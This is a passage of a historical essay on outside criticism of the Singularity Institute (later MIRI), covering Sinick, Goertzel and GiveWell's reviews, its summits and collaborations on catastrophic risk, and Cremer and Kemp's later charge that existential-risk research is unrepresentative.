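Sinick's last two posts, on self-doubt and on transparency, included personal criticisms that made many readers uncomfortable. He soon regretted his approach. In *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, Sinick (2010) listed eight of his mistakes. For example, he had begun posting during the Singularity Summit, when the institute's staff were too busy to reply, and he had not shown drafts to any of its supporters. Through long conversations with Shulman afterwards, he learned of work that he considered valuable.

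In February 2014 Sinick added notes to his old posts. He wrote that the first post gave a "somewhat unrepresentative picture" of the institute, and that his concerns were legitimate but less important than he had thought. He also wrote that the institute had changed substantially and that his criticisms no longer applied. This carries more weight than a denial from the staff would, since Sinick was taking back his own words. But he did not identify which facts he had got wrong or explain away the meteorite remark, which Yudkowsky did make.

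### Goertzel's search for the argument

Ben Goertzel knew the institute much better than Sinick did. In IEET's version of his essay, he said that the institute had been "quite good to me, overall" and that he had enjoyed all its summits. But he rejected what he called its "Scary Idea", that anyone who built an advanced AI would very likely end the human race by accident.

Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, complained that he had never seen a clear logical argument for this idea "laid out anywhere", although he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on related subjects. He found this strange in a community so interested in rationality, and put an argument together himself. In his version, if someone builds an advanced AI without a provably friendly design, it will probably go through a hard takeoff. The resulting superhuman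 mind will probably be one of the vast majority of possible minds that do not fit well with complex and fragile human values, and it would not keep people happy, or keep them around at all. Goertzel thought the argument made sense for anyone who accepted its premises, but he did not accept them.

Someone who gives each of the three steps a 90 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it, should put the chance of disaster at about 73 per cent (0.9³). Someone who gives each step 70 per cent should put it at about 34 per cent, which is still terrifying but not "highly likely", even though this person finds every step likely. Unless the institute identified its steps, outsiders could not tell which one they disagreed with, and its staff could easily conclude that the outsiders had not understood the argument.

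LessWrong's members posted extracts from Goertzel's essay and argued about them at length. In January 2012 the institute's new executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, began a public debate with Goertzel. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) starts with a list of points on which the two agreed, including that humans were on a risky course.

### GiveWell's interview

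GiveWell, an American organisation that evaluates charities for donors, made the most thorough assessment. When its supporters kept asking about the institute, GiveWell (2010) answered that AI risks deserved serious discussion and that it was a shame many people laughed them off, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors.

Holden Karnofsky, one of GiveWell's directors, interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011. According to his published notes, which include comments by the staff, the institute was spending about $500,000 a year. Its income over the previous year had been between $500,000 and $700,000, of which Thiel had given $250,000. The staff had no immediate plans that required more money, though they thought a project to build a Friendly AI could one day cost several million dollars a year.

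Karnofsky accepted that an unfriendly AI could destroy humanity and that a friendly one would do enormous good, but he had doubts about the team. Many impressive people had spoken at the institute's summits, but few had endorsed its mission or its ability to achieve it, and the experts he knew mostly disagreed with the institute. The staff cited Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as supporters. Tallinn had spent several days around San Francisco looking for someone with a good rebuttal and had not found one.

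Karnofsky also wanted to see achievements that many people attempt and few manage, such as patents, scientific publications or successful products. He did not think the mission strictly required them. But he argued that people with rare insight should be able to turn that insight into something others could recognise, and that trying to do so would make them answerable to more than their own intuitions.

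The staff replied that they had often changed direction. Yudkowsky, for instance, had abandoned a programming language called Flare after deciding it solved the wrong problem. The staff also feared that publishing insights into how to build AI would help someone build a dangerous AI. Karnofsky suggested working on something harmless, such as translation software.

The fear was reasonable, but it made the institute very hard to judge, because outsiders could not easily tell whether it was hiding its best work or had none. Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds that the team is exceptional, and thinks an exceptional team had a 60 per cent chance of producing something impressive by now and an ordinary team a 20 per cent chance. Finding nothing impressive should lower the estimated probability that the team is exceptional from 50 to 33 per cent (0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.8)). If changes of direction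 and secrecy reduced the exceptional team's chance to 40 per cent, the estimate should fall only to about 43 per cent (0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.8)). The staff's explanations should therefore have reduced Karnofsky's doubts, but they gave him no reason for confidence.

Both sides rejected "Pascal's Mugging", the argument that a tiny chance of saving humanity is enough to justify a donation. The institute deserves credit for this, because it could have used the argument to avoid showing that it was competent.

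Karnofsky then discussed the institute with Tallinn. In their published exchange (Tallinn and Karnofsky 2011), Tallinn quoted an endorsement from Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead developer of general AI. Looks had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right!"

### Karnofsky's review

In May 2012, Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. He posted the review only on LessWrong, where he expected everyone interested to see it. He had sent Muehlhauser a draft. Sinick also read a draft, as did Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

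Karnofsky objected that nobody could test the institute's plan before relying on it. Even if the institute designed a Friendly AI and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people checked the proof of its safety, he put the chance of disaster at more than 90 per cent if anyone switched it on. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can try them out and correct them. Such a launch would place "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory". He had no tight argument for the figure, but the objection is serious for any small group that means to act on everyone's behalf.

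Karnofsky also argued that the institute had neglected a safer alternative, a "tool" AI that would work out and display options, as Google Maps does with routes, and leave people to act on them. Yudkowsky answered that a superhuman tool would have hidden dangers too, and that designing one would take the same kind of specialist.

Karnofsky thought the institute's staff and supporters believed themselves to be more rational than the rest of the population, and he knew of no compelling evidence that they were. He had read most of Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning and enjoyed them. But he wrote in the review that an enjoyable series of essays on the qualities of a good basketball player would not show that the author could play.

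He thought this belief was already doing damage. When other people rejected the institute's arguments, it often seemed to blame their inferior rationality instead of re-examining the arguments. He also thought the institute was too selective about whom it hired and whose feedback it took seriously, and too confident in untested theories. In his account, a belief in one's own superiority could lead to isolation even if nobody intended it, which fits what Sinick had reported about Vassar.

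Karnofsky's own standard was elitist in a different way. He wrote that the best evidence of superior rationality would be objectively impressive achievements, such as successful businesses and prestigious awards, or the accumulation of wealth and power. Many careful people would fail that test because they were poor, unlucky or working on something unfashionable. Even if the institute had passed, it would not have answered Hibbard's objection, because a rich and admired institute could still have ignored the public.

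Outside support still looked weak to him. After watching Thiel and Kurzweil speak at the summits, he had the impression that both disagreed with the institute's specific views. Thiel wanted faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil relied on transparency and strong institutions to keep AI safe. He said he would change his mind somewhat if either man clearly endorsed the institute's arguments.

He was also bothered by a theft of $118,803, about 22 per cent of the institute's $541,080 budget for the year. He advised donors who cared about the mission to withhold their money, perhaps saving it in a fund for other organisations working on existential risk. But he thought the cause itself was promising, and he promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply.

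### What Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky conceded

Muehlhauser agreed with much of the review before it appeared. He told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or wrong in ways that the institute had never clearly explained. In the comments, he wrote more bluntly that when he started as an intern in April 2011, he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that anyone donate, because he could see the institute from the inside "and it wasn't pretty". After he became director, he called the institute's advisers, and most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

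He pointed out that a beginner's manual for nonprofits recommended a donor database, a strategic plan and proper bookkeeping. The main obstacle, he wrote, had been "a gap in general rationality" rather than a lack of money. As director of an institute that promoted rationality, he was conceding the central charge, at least about management.

Yudkowsky replied that he had known he could not run the organisation himself, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either. Generous funding had kept it alive long enough to find Muehlhauser. One reader remarked that very few established organisations would have handed control to an untrained intern. Yudkowsky's reply suggests that he did not think he was the only competent person there, but he was admitting weakness only as a manager. His meteorite remark was about the research, where he had conceded much less.

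In his formal answer, *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012), he thanked Karnofsky for the "rare gift" of detailed and helpful criticism. He argued that judging which AI designs are safe takes skills that people build over years, so the world needs full-time specialists in Friendly AI, just as it needs specialists in evaluating charities. He added that he did not mean that only experts should join the discussion. This position is more modest than the meteorite remark, because other people can train for a profession.

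He also offered to show a neutral judge how any sufficiently precise design would go wrong. He preferred showing a judge to showing the inventor, because inventors usually protested that they had meant something else. A judge would have been a real outside check, but he did not suggest who the judge should be.

In his longer answer, *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Muehlhauser accepted that the institute's arguments were often vague. He also wrote that if someone founded an equally flexible and more effective organisation, the institute should probably close and try to pass its donors and best staff to the new one. One reader, who was not reassured, reported that a friend studying accounting would never give to a charity without an outside audit, and that neither of them could find any sign that the institute had one.

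Karnofsky appreciated the replies but kept his view. Muehlhauser had cited three main achievements: Yudkowsky's essays, his Harry Potter fan fiction (which had attracted mathematicians and programmers), and the summits. Karnofsky had enjoyed all three but did not find them sufficient. He thought an organisation with a broader mission needed a more impressive team, because donors would have fewer specific results to judge it by.

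### What changed between 2011 and 2013

The institute hired Muehlhauser as a research fellow in September 2011, in the same month as a new director of development, Louie Helm, and made him executive director that November. His comment under the review lists 18 changes since September. They include these:

| | Before September 2011 | May 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Very few peer-reviewed publications | More due in 2012 than in all earlier years combined |
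| Planning | No strategic plan | A plan that the board had approved |
| Reporting | Very little news about its work | Monthly progress reports and three public question-and-answer sessions |
| Explaining the danger | More than a million words of essays, or one academic chapter | A plain-language introduction in several languages |
| Decision theory | No full account of its main result in a form most researchers could follow | An outside philosopher, Rachael Briggs, under contract to write one |
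| Money | Too little monitoring to notice the theft | Three or four people regularly checking the accounts |

Muehlhauser said the list showed only that the institute was finally reaching a basic level of organisation, not that it was "looking really great". The publications figure was a forecast, and the institute was starting from very little.

Outside criticism explains at most some of the changes. Most came after Karnofsky's 2011 interview but before his review, and some came before both. The board had been meeting monthly since February 2010, and staff had compiled monthly financial reports since December 2010. The interview may still have helped, since staff had told Karnofsky that his view was fair for an outsider and that they were working to prove themselves.

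In early 2013 the institute, by then called MIRI, turned from strategy to technical research, which it pursued mainly through research workshops. One workshop in November 2012 had already produced a result in mathematical logic that a participant later presented at Harvard. MIRI left most of its community-building to a new group, the Center for Applied Rationality, and to others. This partly addressed Karnofsky's complaint that the staff spent too much time on activities unrelated to their goals.

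Karnofsky was still not convinced. In October 2013, he and two researchers who shared some of his doubts, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky. Karnofsky opens the published transcript (MIRI, 2014) by saying that the three critics often told one another they could not believe how bad MIRI's strategy was. Steinhardt questioned whether mathematicians had the best skills for the problem. Amodei doubted that an AI would be dangerous just because it included the kind of statistical learning that Google was likely to use. Companies have since built the leading AI systems mainly from statistical learning, so this was a good topic to raise.

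Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He had never had much hope of handing safety results to an unrelated AI project decades later. In his view, the project that succeeded would not have to be MIRI's own, but its builders would have to be far more worried about safety than those of any AI project at the time. Muehlhauser said he wanted "literally the smartest people in the world" to work on the technical problems. The institute had become better run and easier to question, but it still intended to rely on very few, exceptional people.

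### O'Neil's charge of elitism

Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician and data scientist, wrote *Singularity Institute and Google* (O'Neil, 2013) in response to the news that Google had hired Kurzweil. She thought the Singularity appealed to technically minded men because it let them feel chosen to join the gods for their intelligence. She found "creepy elitism" in an essay by Muehlhauser, which said that a banker could do more good by giving money away than a charity worker or a researcher could.

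Muehlhauser's claim rests partly on arithmetic. One of the institute's researchers earned $36,000 a year in 2011, so a banker who gave $72,000 a year could have paid two such salaries. This works only if the institute was short of money rather than good people, but its staff had told Karnofsky that they did not yet need more money. Muehlhauser was also not claiming that bankers matter more than other people or should have more say. He had written that donating was the best way for most people to help, which gave ordinary people a role but no part in making decisions.

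O'Neil's readers corrected several of her facts. She had relied on a newspaper article for the institute's links to Google, but the article was about Singularity University, a separate organisation. One commenter, who worked at Google, said that the company had no official ties to the institute but plenty of unofficial ones. He had once taken a month off to work at the institute. Another pointed out that Kurzweil, Muehlhauser and Vinge, all of whom she had quoted, would refuse to endorse one another's statements. Muehlhauser, for example, did not share Kurzweil's confidence that the Singularity would turn out well.

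The institute was changing its name to prevent this kind of confusion, and it had just sold the right to run its summit to Singularity University. But O'Neil's mistakes did not affect her main question, which was what would happen if people who believed in a Singularity controlled a powerful company, and what they planned for everyone else. The institute had described an answer in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* but could not make Google follow it.

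### Was the institute closed to outsiders?

The institute was fairly open to its critics. Sinick and Karnofsky published on LessWrong, the movement's own forum. Three of Sinick's critical posts scored between 20 and 40 points, meaning more readers voted for them than against. Muehlhauser publicly described the institute's failings and reported that the board had not reprimanded him or even asked him about it. Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014) were still debating existential risk in public two years after the review.

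Shortly before Sinick's first post, Yudkowsky deleted a post by a contributor called Roko, who then left the site. One newcomer wrote that an outsider who heard about the episode could reasonably conclude that "some loony cult thing" was going on. Other readers tested LessWrong against published checklists for recognising cults and disagreed about the result. But they argued about this on LessWrong itself, in the comments under Sinick's post, where one of them published Yudkowsky's salary from the institute's tax return.

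Critics also found it easier to get a hearing if they were comfortable with technical argument and agreed that advanced AI deserved serious attention, and Sinick, Goertzel and Karnofsky met both conditions. Sinick thought he had lost some readers by stating his conclusions before explaining them, which suggests that even a sympathetic mathematician had to learn how to address this audience. Someone who thought the subject was a distraction from poverty, or who wanted elected governments to decide, would have found it much harder.

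An institute can also answer every objection without changing its plans. Karnofsky and Sinick had some influence because they could advise donors not to give. People who neither gave to the institute nor wrote on its forum had no such influence, although its plans concerned them just as much.

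## Joint work with other groups on catastrophic risk, 2006–2015

The Singularity Institute's most public meeting with outsiders was the Singularity Summit, which it ran every year from 2006 to 2012. It organised the first one with Stanford University's Symbolic Systems Program, according to the announcement *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*. Upcoming's *Singularity Summit at Stanford* (2006) advertised free admission and about 1,800 seats. A report quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford* said all the seats had filled and another 1,000 people were on the waiting list.

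The summit soon became more expensive. Tyler Emerson, then the institute's director, set the 2007 price at $50 to attract a large audience (Emerson 2007, *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*). About 600 people came. By 2009, when the summit moved to New York, a ticket cost $498, and Forbes (2009) reported more than 800 attendees. Two of them were hedge-fund managers who flew in from London because they considered the Singularity vital to their long-term investments. Few people without a generous employer would have paid that much, though MIRI's website offers free recordings of most of the talks.

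### Critics on the platform

McKibben gave his 2006 talk, "Being Good Enough", from Maine through a life-size video link. Hughes, whose absence Hibbard had complained about, spoke in 2007. In his talk, *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, he said that self-willed machines more intelligent than people were very likely within fifty years, and that society would have to take steps to stop them from threatening everyone else. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, reported that Hughes suggested treating such machines like nuclear weapons, so that only governments could own them. This proposal was close to the strict version of Hibbard's draft law.

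Other speakers doubted the forecasts. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, pointed out in 2007 that the world economy had grown at a fairly steady 1.6 per cent a year for a century, with no sign of speeding up. Kurzweil replied that his forecasts were mainly about information technology, and that economic statistics miss most of the improvement in products such as computers. Horgan debated Kurzweil on stage the following year.

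Critics could speak without having much effect. A writer for The New Atlantis, a journal often sceptical of new technology, complained that Kurzweil walked on at the 2009 summit with a pad of paper and commented on the earlier speakers, and that the next day he recited answers to his critics, mostly from his book. The writer heard many attendees say they wanted more discussion with the speakers.

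MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists nearly 150 talks and panels over the seven years. McKibben is the only well-known environmental campaigner among the speakers, and no speaker represented a trade union, a disarmament campaign or a development charity. Marshall Brain, a technology writer, spoke about robots and unemployment in 2008, but he did not represent workers. The summit was much better at reaching scientists and investors. Legg and his DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke in 2010, and Thiel became one of the company's first investors.

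### The 2008 book and conference

The Singularity Institute worked with a much wider range of specialists through the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre that Bostrom had founded at Oxford in 2005. Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which included Hughes's chapter on millennialism and others on asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change, pandemics and nuclear war. According to FHI's page on the book, twenty-six experts were involved. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote the foreword.

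Yudkowsky wrote two chapters of the book, one about AI and one about cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in judgement. The second was potentially useful to all the other contributors, since someone who studies asteroids can misjudge a small probability as easily as someone who studies AI. But he wrote both chapters alone, and contributing to the same book requires less cooperation than doing research together.

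The authors met in Oxford that July. The Oxford Martin School's *Conference* (2008) notice described an attempt to bring together scholars from many disciplines to discuss shared problems and methods. Yudkowsky lectured twice. Joseph Cirincione, president of the Ploughshares Fund, a foundation that funds work on nuclear disarmament, also spoke. According to Reason's *The End of Humanity*, he told the audience that the world's nuclear arsenals had shrunk from 65,000 weapons to 26,000, and that he saw an opportunity to abolish them.

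Yudkowsky said of AI that "you cannot throw money or regulations at this problem for an easy solution", and recommended mathematical research on Friendly AI. He also called AI a "global catastrophic opportunity", because a friendly superintelligence could help deal with the other dangers. This gave him a reason to rank his own subject above the other speakers' subjects. But nobody knew how to build a Friendly AI, whereas disarmament had already removed 60 per cent of the weapons.

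FHI asked the participants to estimate the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, published the median answers, including these:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
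| The biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results cautiously, because the survey was informal and people who attend a conference about catastrophes probably worry about them more than most experts do. Still, the estimates help explain why people who took one another seriously went on working separately. Respondents thought nuclear war was twice as likely as AI to kill a billion people, but AI was five times as likely to kill everyone. A disarmament campaigner and a singularitarian could accept all these estimates and still choose different causes, depending on how much worse they thought extinction was than a billion deaths.

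The participants disagreed more about what to do. Several wanted governments to pursue nuclear disarmament, and some were interested in worldwide regulation of biotechnology. Some wanted governments to avoid funding AI and other emerging technologies, while others wanted crash programmes to make sure these technologies ended up in the right hands.

### A day with British officials

The day after the conference, 28 people attended a workshop to advise the British government. They included Yudkowsky, Hughes, Cirincione, an official from the environment department and another from the Cabinet Office. The workshop is better evidence against isolationism than the summits, because the officials had no connection with transhumanism and could act on what they heard.

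*Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (Tickell, 2008) lists as its main recommendations that the government do more to stop the spread of highly enriched uranium, create a stable market for investment in adapting to disasters, and promote an international process to identify ways of regulating dangerous biotechnology. None of the recommendations was about AI. One concerned the risk that cognitive biases could distort official assessments of risk, which was the subject of one of Yudkowsky's chapters. He was not one of the workshop's speakers, and the record does not attribute the advice to any particular person.

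One participant in the discussion blamed financial disasters partly on the best minds working in business rather than regulation. Yudkowsky had treated a similar gap as a reason not to regulate AI in his earlier argument with Hibbard. It is also a reason to recruit better regulators.

No representative of a trade union or development charity attended the workshop. The participants discussed the possibility that rising seas would flood almost all of Bangladesh and force its people to move, but nobody there represented Bangladeshis.

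### Many organisations, few people

On 14 November 2008 IEET, the Lifeboat Foundation and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) held a seminar in California about global catastrophic risks. The Lifeboat Foundation promotes defences against threats to human survival, and CRN studied the dangers of molecular manufacturing. Lifeboat Foundation (2008) announced that "the Lifeboat Foundation's" Jamais Cascio, James Hughes, Mike Treder and Eliezer Yudkowsky would take part. KurzweilAI's *GLOBAL CATASTROPHIC RISKS* (2008) listed the same four men under four other organisations: the Institute for the Future, IEET, CRN and the Singularity Institute.

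Counting organisations would therefore show far more cooperation than counting people. The Oxford conference has the same problem, since IEET's *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford* (2008) credited it to "IEET's Nick Bostrom" and to Ćirković, a new IEET fellow, as well as to FHI. The California seminar involved little money. A month beforehand, the Lifeboat Foundation had raised $1,000 of the $2,500 it wanted to contribute.

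These events are still evidence that singularitarians did not avoid their critics. Hughes and Yudkowsky appeared at the same events at least four times between September 2007 and November 2008, while Hughes was comparing the Singularity Institute to a messianic movement. The nuclear expert William Potter, who was due to teach at the November seminar, had no such ties to transhumanism. But futurists provided almost all the support for Convergence08, the larger meeting that followed the seminar. Foresight Nanotech Institute's *nano bio info cogno revolutions to be explored at convergence08 unconference* listed the Singularity Institute as a backer alongside Humanity+, two life-extension groups, Foresight itself and the Long Now Foundation, which encourages long-term thinking.

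Even the Lifeboat Foundation, the broadest of these groups, gave environmental campaigners little to join. It had current programmes against asteroids, pandemics and nanotechnological weapons, but its "ClimateShield" was only planned. The foundation was more willing to suppress dangerous knowledge than Yudkowsky had been in the *Principles*, and it opposed the US government's publication of the recipe for the 1918 flu virus.

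### Oxford, Cambridge and effective altruism

The ties with FHI went beyond shared events. Carl Shulman, who had worked for the Singularity Institute, was an FHI research associate by 2013. Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute wrote a paper together on why predictions about AI are unreliable, and Armstrong spoke on the subject at the 2012 summit. Krakovna's *Organizations focusing on existential risks*, a set of slides from about 2014, lists this paper as an example of MIRI's research. The same slide also lists a paper by Hibbard on how to avoid unintended behaviour in AI.

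Jaan Tallinn, who also supported MIRI, founded the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012 with Rees and the philosopher Huw Price. The centre planned to study global warming and synthetic biology as well as AI, and to connect universities with industry. Rees and Price gave it a standing among scientists that MIRI lacked.

Krakovna's slides also show how this new field saw older organisations. She classed the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Federation of American Scientists as "less focused", although both had worked on nuclear dangers for decades. The description is fair if the subject is human extinction, but it makes people who know how to lobby a government or negotiate a treaty easy to overlook.

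Effective altruism gave singularitarians their closest connection with people who worked on global poverty. Toby Ord, who attended the Oxford workshop as an FHI researcher, co-founded Giving What We Can the following year. Its members promised to give at least a tenth of their income to fight poverty in poor countries. GiveWell evaluated charities working on poverty, and Karnofsky planned to attend the 2010 summit despite his doubts about the Singularity Institute. The two sides shared people, donors and a habit of comparing causes by how much good an extra donation would do. The connection was with people who gave to development charities and studied them, not with the charities themselves or the people they helped.

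### Why "our kind" can't cooperate

Yudkowsky thought that people like him were remarkably bad at working together. In *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate*, which the LessWrong post *Seq Rerun Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate* dates to 20 March 2009, he compared two fundraising appeals. At his childhood synagogue, members called out their pledges from their seats. When he emailed an appeal for the Singularity Institute in its early years, people immediately began posting reasons not to give. Some questioned the institute's mission, and others suggested donors it might approach but did not offer to contact them.

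Donations were also arriving, including one of $111.11 with an affectionate note. But no donor announced a gift on the mailing lists, so each donor saw only objections. If 30 people had given silently and 10 had objected publicly, readers would have seen 10 critics and no supporters.

*Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate*, in the later Read the Sequences edition, gives two reasons why rationalists struggle to cooperate. The first is a culture of objection, in which people show their intelligence by finding flaws and feel embarrassed to say they agree. Yudkowsky imagined a lecture after which everyone in the queue for the microphone praised the speaker, and thought his readers would run screaming from the room. He argued that a group that permits only disagreement is as irrational as a cult that permits only agreement. The second reason is shame about strong feelings, which makes it awkward to say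 that a cause is worth great sacrifice. He wanted aspiring rationalists to practise agreeing as well as arguing, and even to turn up in uniform some days.

He rejected the flattering explanation that his side lost because its members were too intelligent for the crowd. In his view, "our exclusively individualist traditions sabotage our ability to cooperate." This was a considerable change from the *Principles*, where he had treated singularitarians' lack of need for encouragement as a strength.

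Two other essays from that month offered remedies. In one, on the conditions people set for joining a group, he argued that his readers withheld their help over flaws too small to justify it. He thought that people unwilling to fix a problem themselves should usually contribute despite it. In the other, he argued that many causes would gain from a more rational public and should help one another create one instead of competing for the same supporters.

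This explanation of the institute's fundraising is plausible, but it lets a fundraiser attribute refusals to his audience's habits without asking whether their objections were right, and some of Karnofsky's later ones were. Yudkowsky anticipated this problem, writing that both support and criticism should be public. One reader suggested a less comfortable explanation, that rationalists had too little respect for the opinions of people they considered less intelligent.

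The essay is also mostly about rationalists failing to support their own projects, and it does not discuss alliances with unions or environmental groups. But the habits it describes would make such alliances even harder, because coalition partners usually have to tolerate slogans and arguments they would never use themselves.

### The case for specialising

Singularitarians argued early on that a small group may do the most good by working on a problem that everyone else neglects. In 2006, Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* quoted a writer who wished for a Singularity movement as large as environmentalism or the civil-rights movement, and lamented that only "a tiny handful of people" were doing anything. The writer evidently did not want the cause to remain exclusive.

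Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), a survey of the field by a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, found that the organisations working on these risks in general, rather than on a single risk, spent a few million dollars a year between them. The largest, FHI and MIRI, each spent about $1.1 million. The Skoll Global Threats Fund alone gave away roughly $10 million in 2011, mostly for work on climate change. Open Philanthropy also explained why this neglect might last: governments and companies have weak incentives to prevent an unlikely disaster that would harm everyone.

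Suppose that each 1 per cent increase in spending on a cause does the same amount of good, however much is already spent on it. An extra $100,000 increases spending by 5 per cent in a $2 million field, but by only 0.01 per cent in a $1 billion field. The donation then does more good in the small field unless a 1 per cent increase does over 500 times as much good in the large one. This is a strong reason for a few dozen people to work on AI and leave climate change to others, and they could do so while fully respecting environmentalists.

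The calculation assumes that the small field can use the money well, which GiveWell doubted. In the comments on GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), the philosopher Nick Beckstead argued that even a very small chance of success could be worth funding. He imagined an effort with a one-in-ten-million chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point. With about seven billion people alive, that would save seven lives on average. He compared funding such an effort to voting, which can be reasonable although one vote almost never decides an election. He conceded that the analogy was imperfect because many other people vote, while very few were working on existential risk. Karnofsky accepted that tiny chances could matter, but not when nobody had good grounds for the numbers.

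Specialisation also justifies less isolation than it may seem to. A group with few staff can decline to campaign on climate change and still ask other movements for advice. Yudkowsky had argued that inspectors could not check what mattered in an AI project. Potter and his colleagues knew a great deal about inspecting secretive nuclear programmes, and consulting them would have taken the institute very little effort. Specialisation does not justify the contempt for regulators in the *Principles* either, since specialists who leave a job to others benefit when those others do it well.

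### Puerto Rico, 2015

At a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) brought people from MIRI, FHI and CSER together with leading AI researchers from universities and companies. The physicist Max Tegmark, who had spoken at the 2011 summit, had founded FLI in 2014 with Tallinn, Krakovna and others. Krakovna had proposed in slides that FLI should "cooperate with sister organizations" and do more than research.

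The conference produced an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and thousands of people eventually signed it. The entrepreneur Elon Musk then gave FLI $10 million for such research, about nine times MIRI's annual budget. That summer FLI awarded the first grants to 37 projects, most of them led by university researchers and one by MIRI. The movement was cooperating with an established profession, and the two shared funding and a research programme as well as a platform.

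FLI deserves most of the credit, since MIRI was a guest at the conference. Some of the invited economists and lawyers studied unemployment and regulation, but trade unions, environmental groups and development charities again had no significant part. The AI researchers were building the technology themselves, and Yudkowsky had been willing to defer to developers as early as the *Principles*, so the researchers' presence is weak evidence that singularitarians would work with people who wanted to restrain developers.

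FLI moved closer to the disarmament movement in July 2015, when it published an open letter from AI and robotics researchers calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Human-rights and disarmament groups had been campaigning against such weapons since 2013.

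## The charge that existential-risk research is unrepresentative, 2021–2026

By 2021 existential risk was an academic field with hundreds of millions of dollars in funding. Karnofsky, who had once advised donors against the Singularity Institute, was by then joint chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which had given $196 million for work on the potential dangers of AI. That December two researchers in the field, Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI in Oxford and Luke Kemp of CSER in Cambridge, revived the charge of elitism. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argued that a small group with unusual values had too much influence over which dangers humanity took seriously and what it did about them.

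They traced the field to Bostrom's papers of the early 2000s and did not discuss the Singularity Institute, so their evidence concerns the singularitarians' successors.

### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp called the field's dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach". It combines transhumanism with two positions in ethics:

- Total utilitarianism holds that people should bring about the greatest possible sum of well-being. Creating a new happy person can therefore be as good as helping someone who already exists.
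- Strong longtermism holds that, in some situations at least, people ought to choose whatever will have the best effects on the far future.

These beliefs shaped the definition of an existential catastrophe. Bostrom included both extinction and a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Under this definition, a world where people lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major new technology would be an existential catastrophe, like extinction by nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp expected many people to find this strange.

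The choice of values can greatly change priorities. Beckstead's imaginary effort has a one-in-ten-million chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If only living people count, it would save seven lives on average. Cremer and Kemp quote a low estimate of 10¹⁶ future people if humanity never leaves Earth, and counting them too raises the average to ten million lives (10⁻⁷ × 10⁻² × 10¹⁶). Someone who sees no duty to bring new people into existence could accept these figures and still put the money elsewhere.

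Cremer and Kemp thought few people shared all these values, but they had little direct evidence. In a survey of philosophers, 23.6 per cent identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, so total utilitarians must be rarer still. For transhumanism, they used the WTA's 2007 survey, which shows who the members were but not how many outsiders agreed with them. Studies of the public had found support for adding future people in some contexts but not others. The techno-utopian approach is probably a minority view, as they said, but nobody had measured how small a minority.

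Cremer and Kemp used the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as a group that random selection would be unlikely to produce and that has the power to make decisions. Every profession meets the first condition. For the second, they cited a UN Secretary-General's report that mentioned existential risks, a reference to Toby Ord by Boris Johnson, then British prime minister, and a think tank that was passing researchers' advice to the British government. These examples show influence rather than the power to make decisions, since ministers can ignore advice. The donors had more of that power, because they decided which research would be done.

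### How values affect estimates of risk

Cremer and Kemp conceded that an unpopular moral view might be correct, but they objected that researchers built their own moral views into estimates that looked scientific. Ord, for example, defined an existential risk as a threat to humanity's long-term potential, and proposed making humanity safe before holding a "Long Reflection" on what that potential was. Cremer and Kemp replied that nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential without first deciding what it is. Extinction is an easier subject because almost everyone wants to avoid it.

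Cremer and Kemp also thought researchers were wrong to judge each danger by whether it could kill everyone by itself. This test favours speculative dangers such as AI, where people can imagine the missing steps, over climate change, where data limit what anyone can plausibly claim. Suppose warming could never kill everyone directly but raises the chance of a nuclear war this century from 10 to 15 per cent, and one such war in ten would end in extinction. Warming then adds half a percentage point to the risk of extinction, but researchers who counted only direct causes would put its contribution at zero. Ord did allow for such indirect "risk factors", but Cremer and Kemp thought nobody knew enough to separate them neatly from direct risks.

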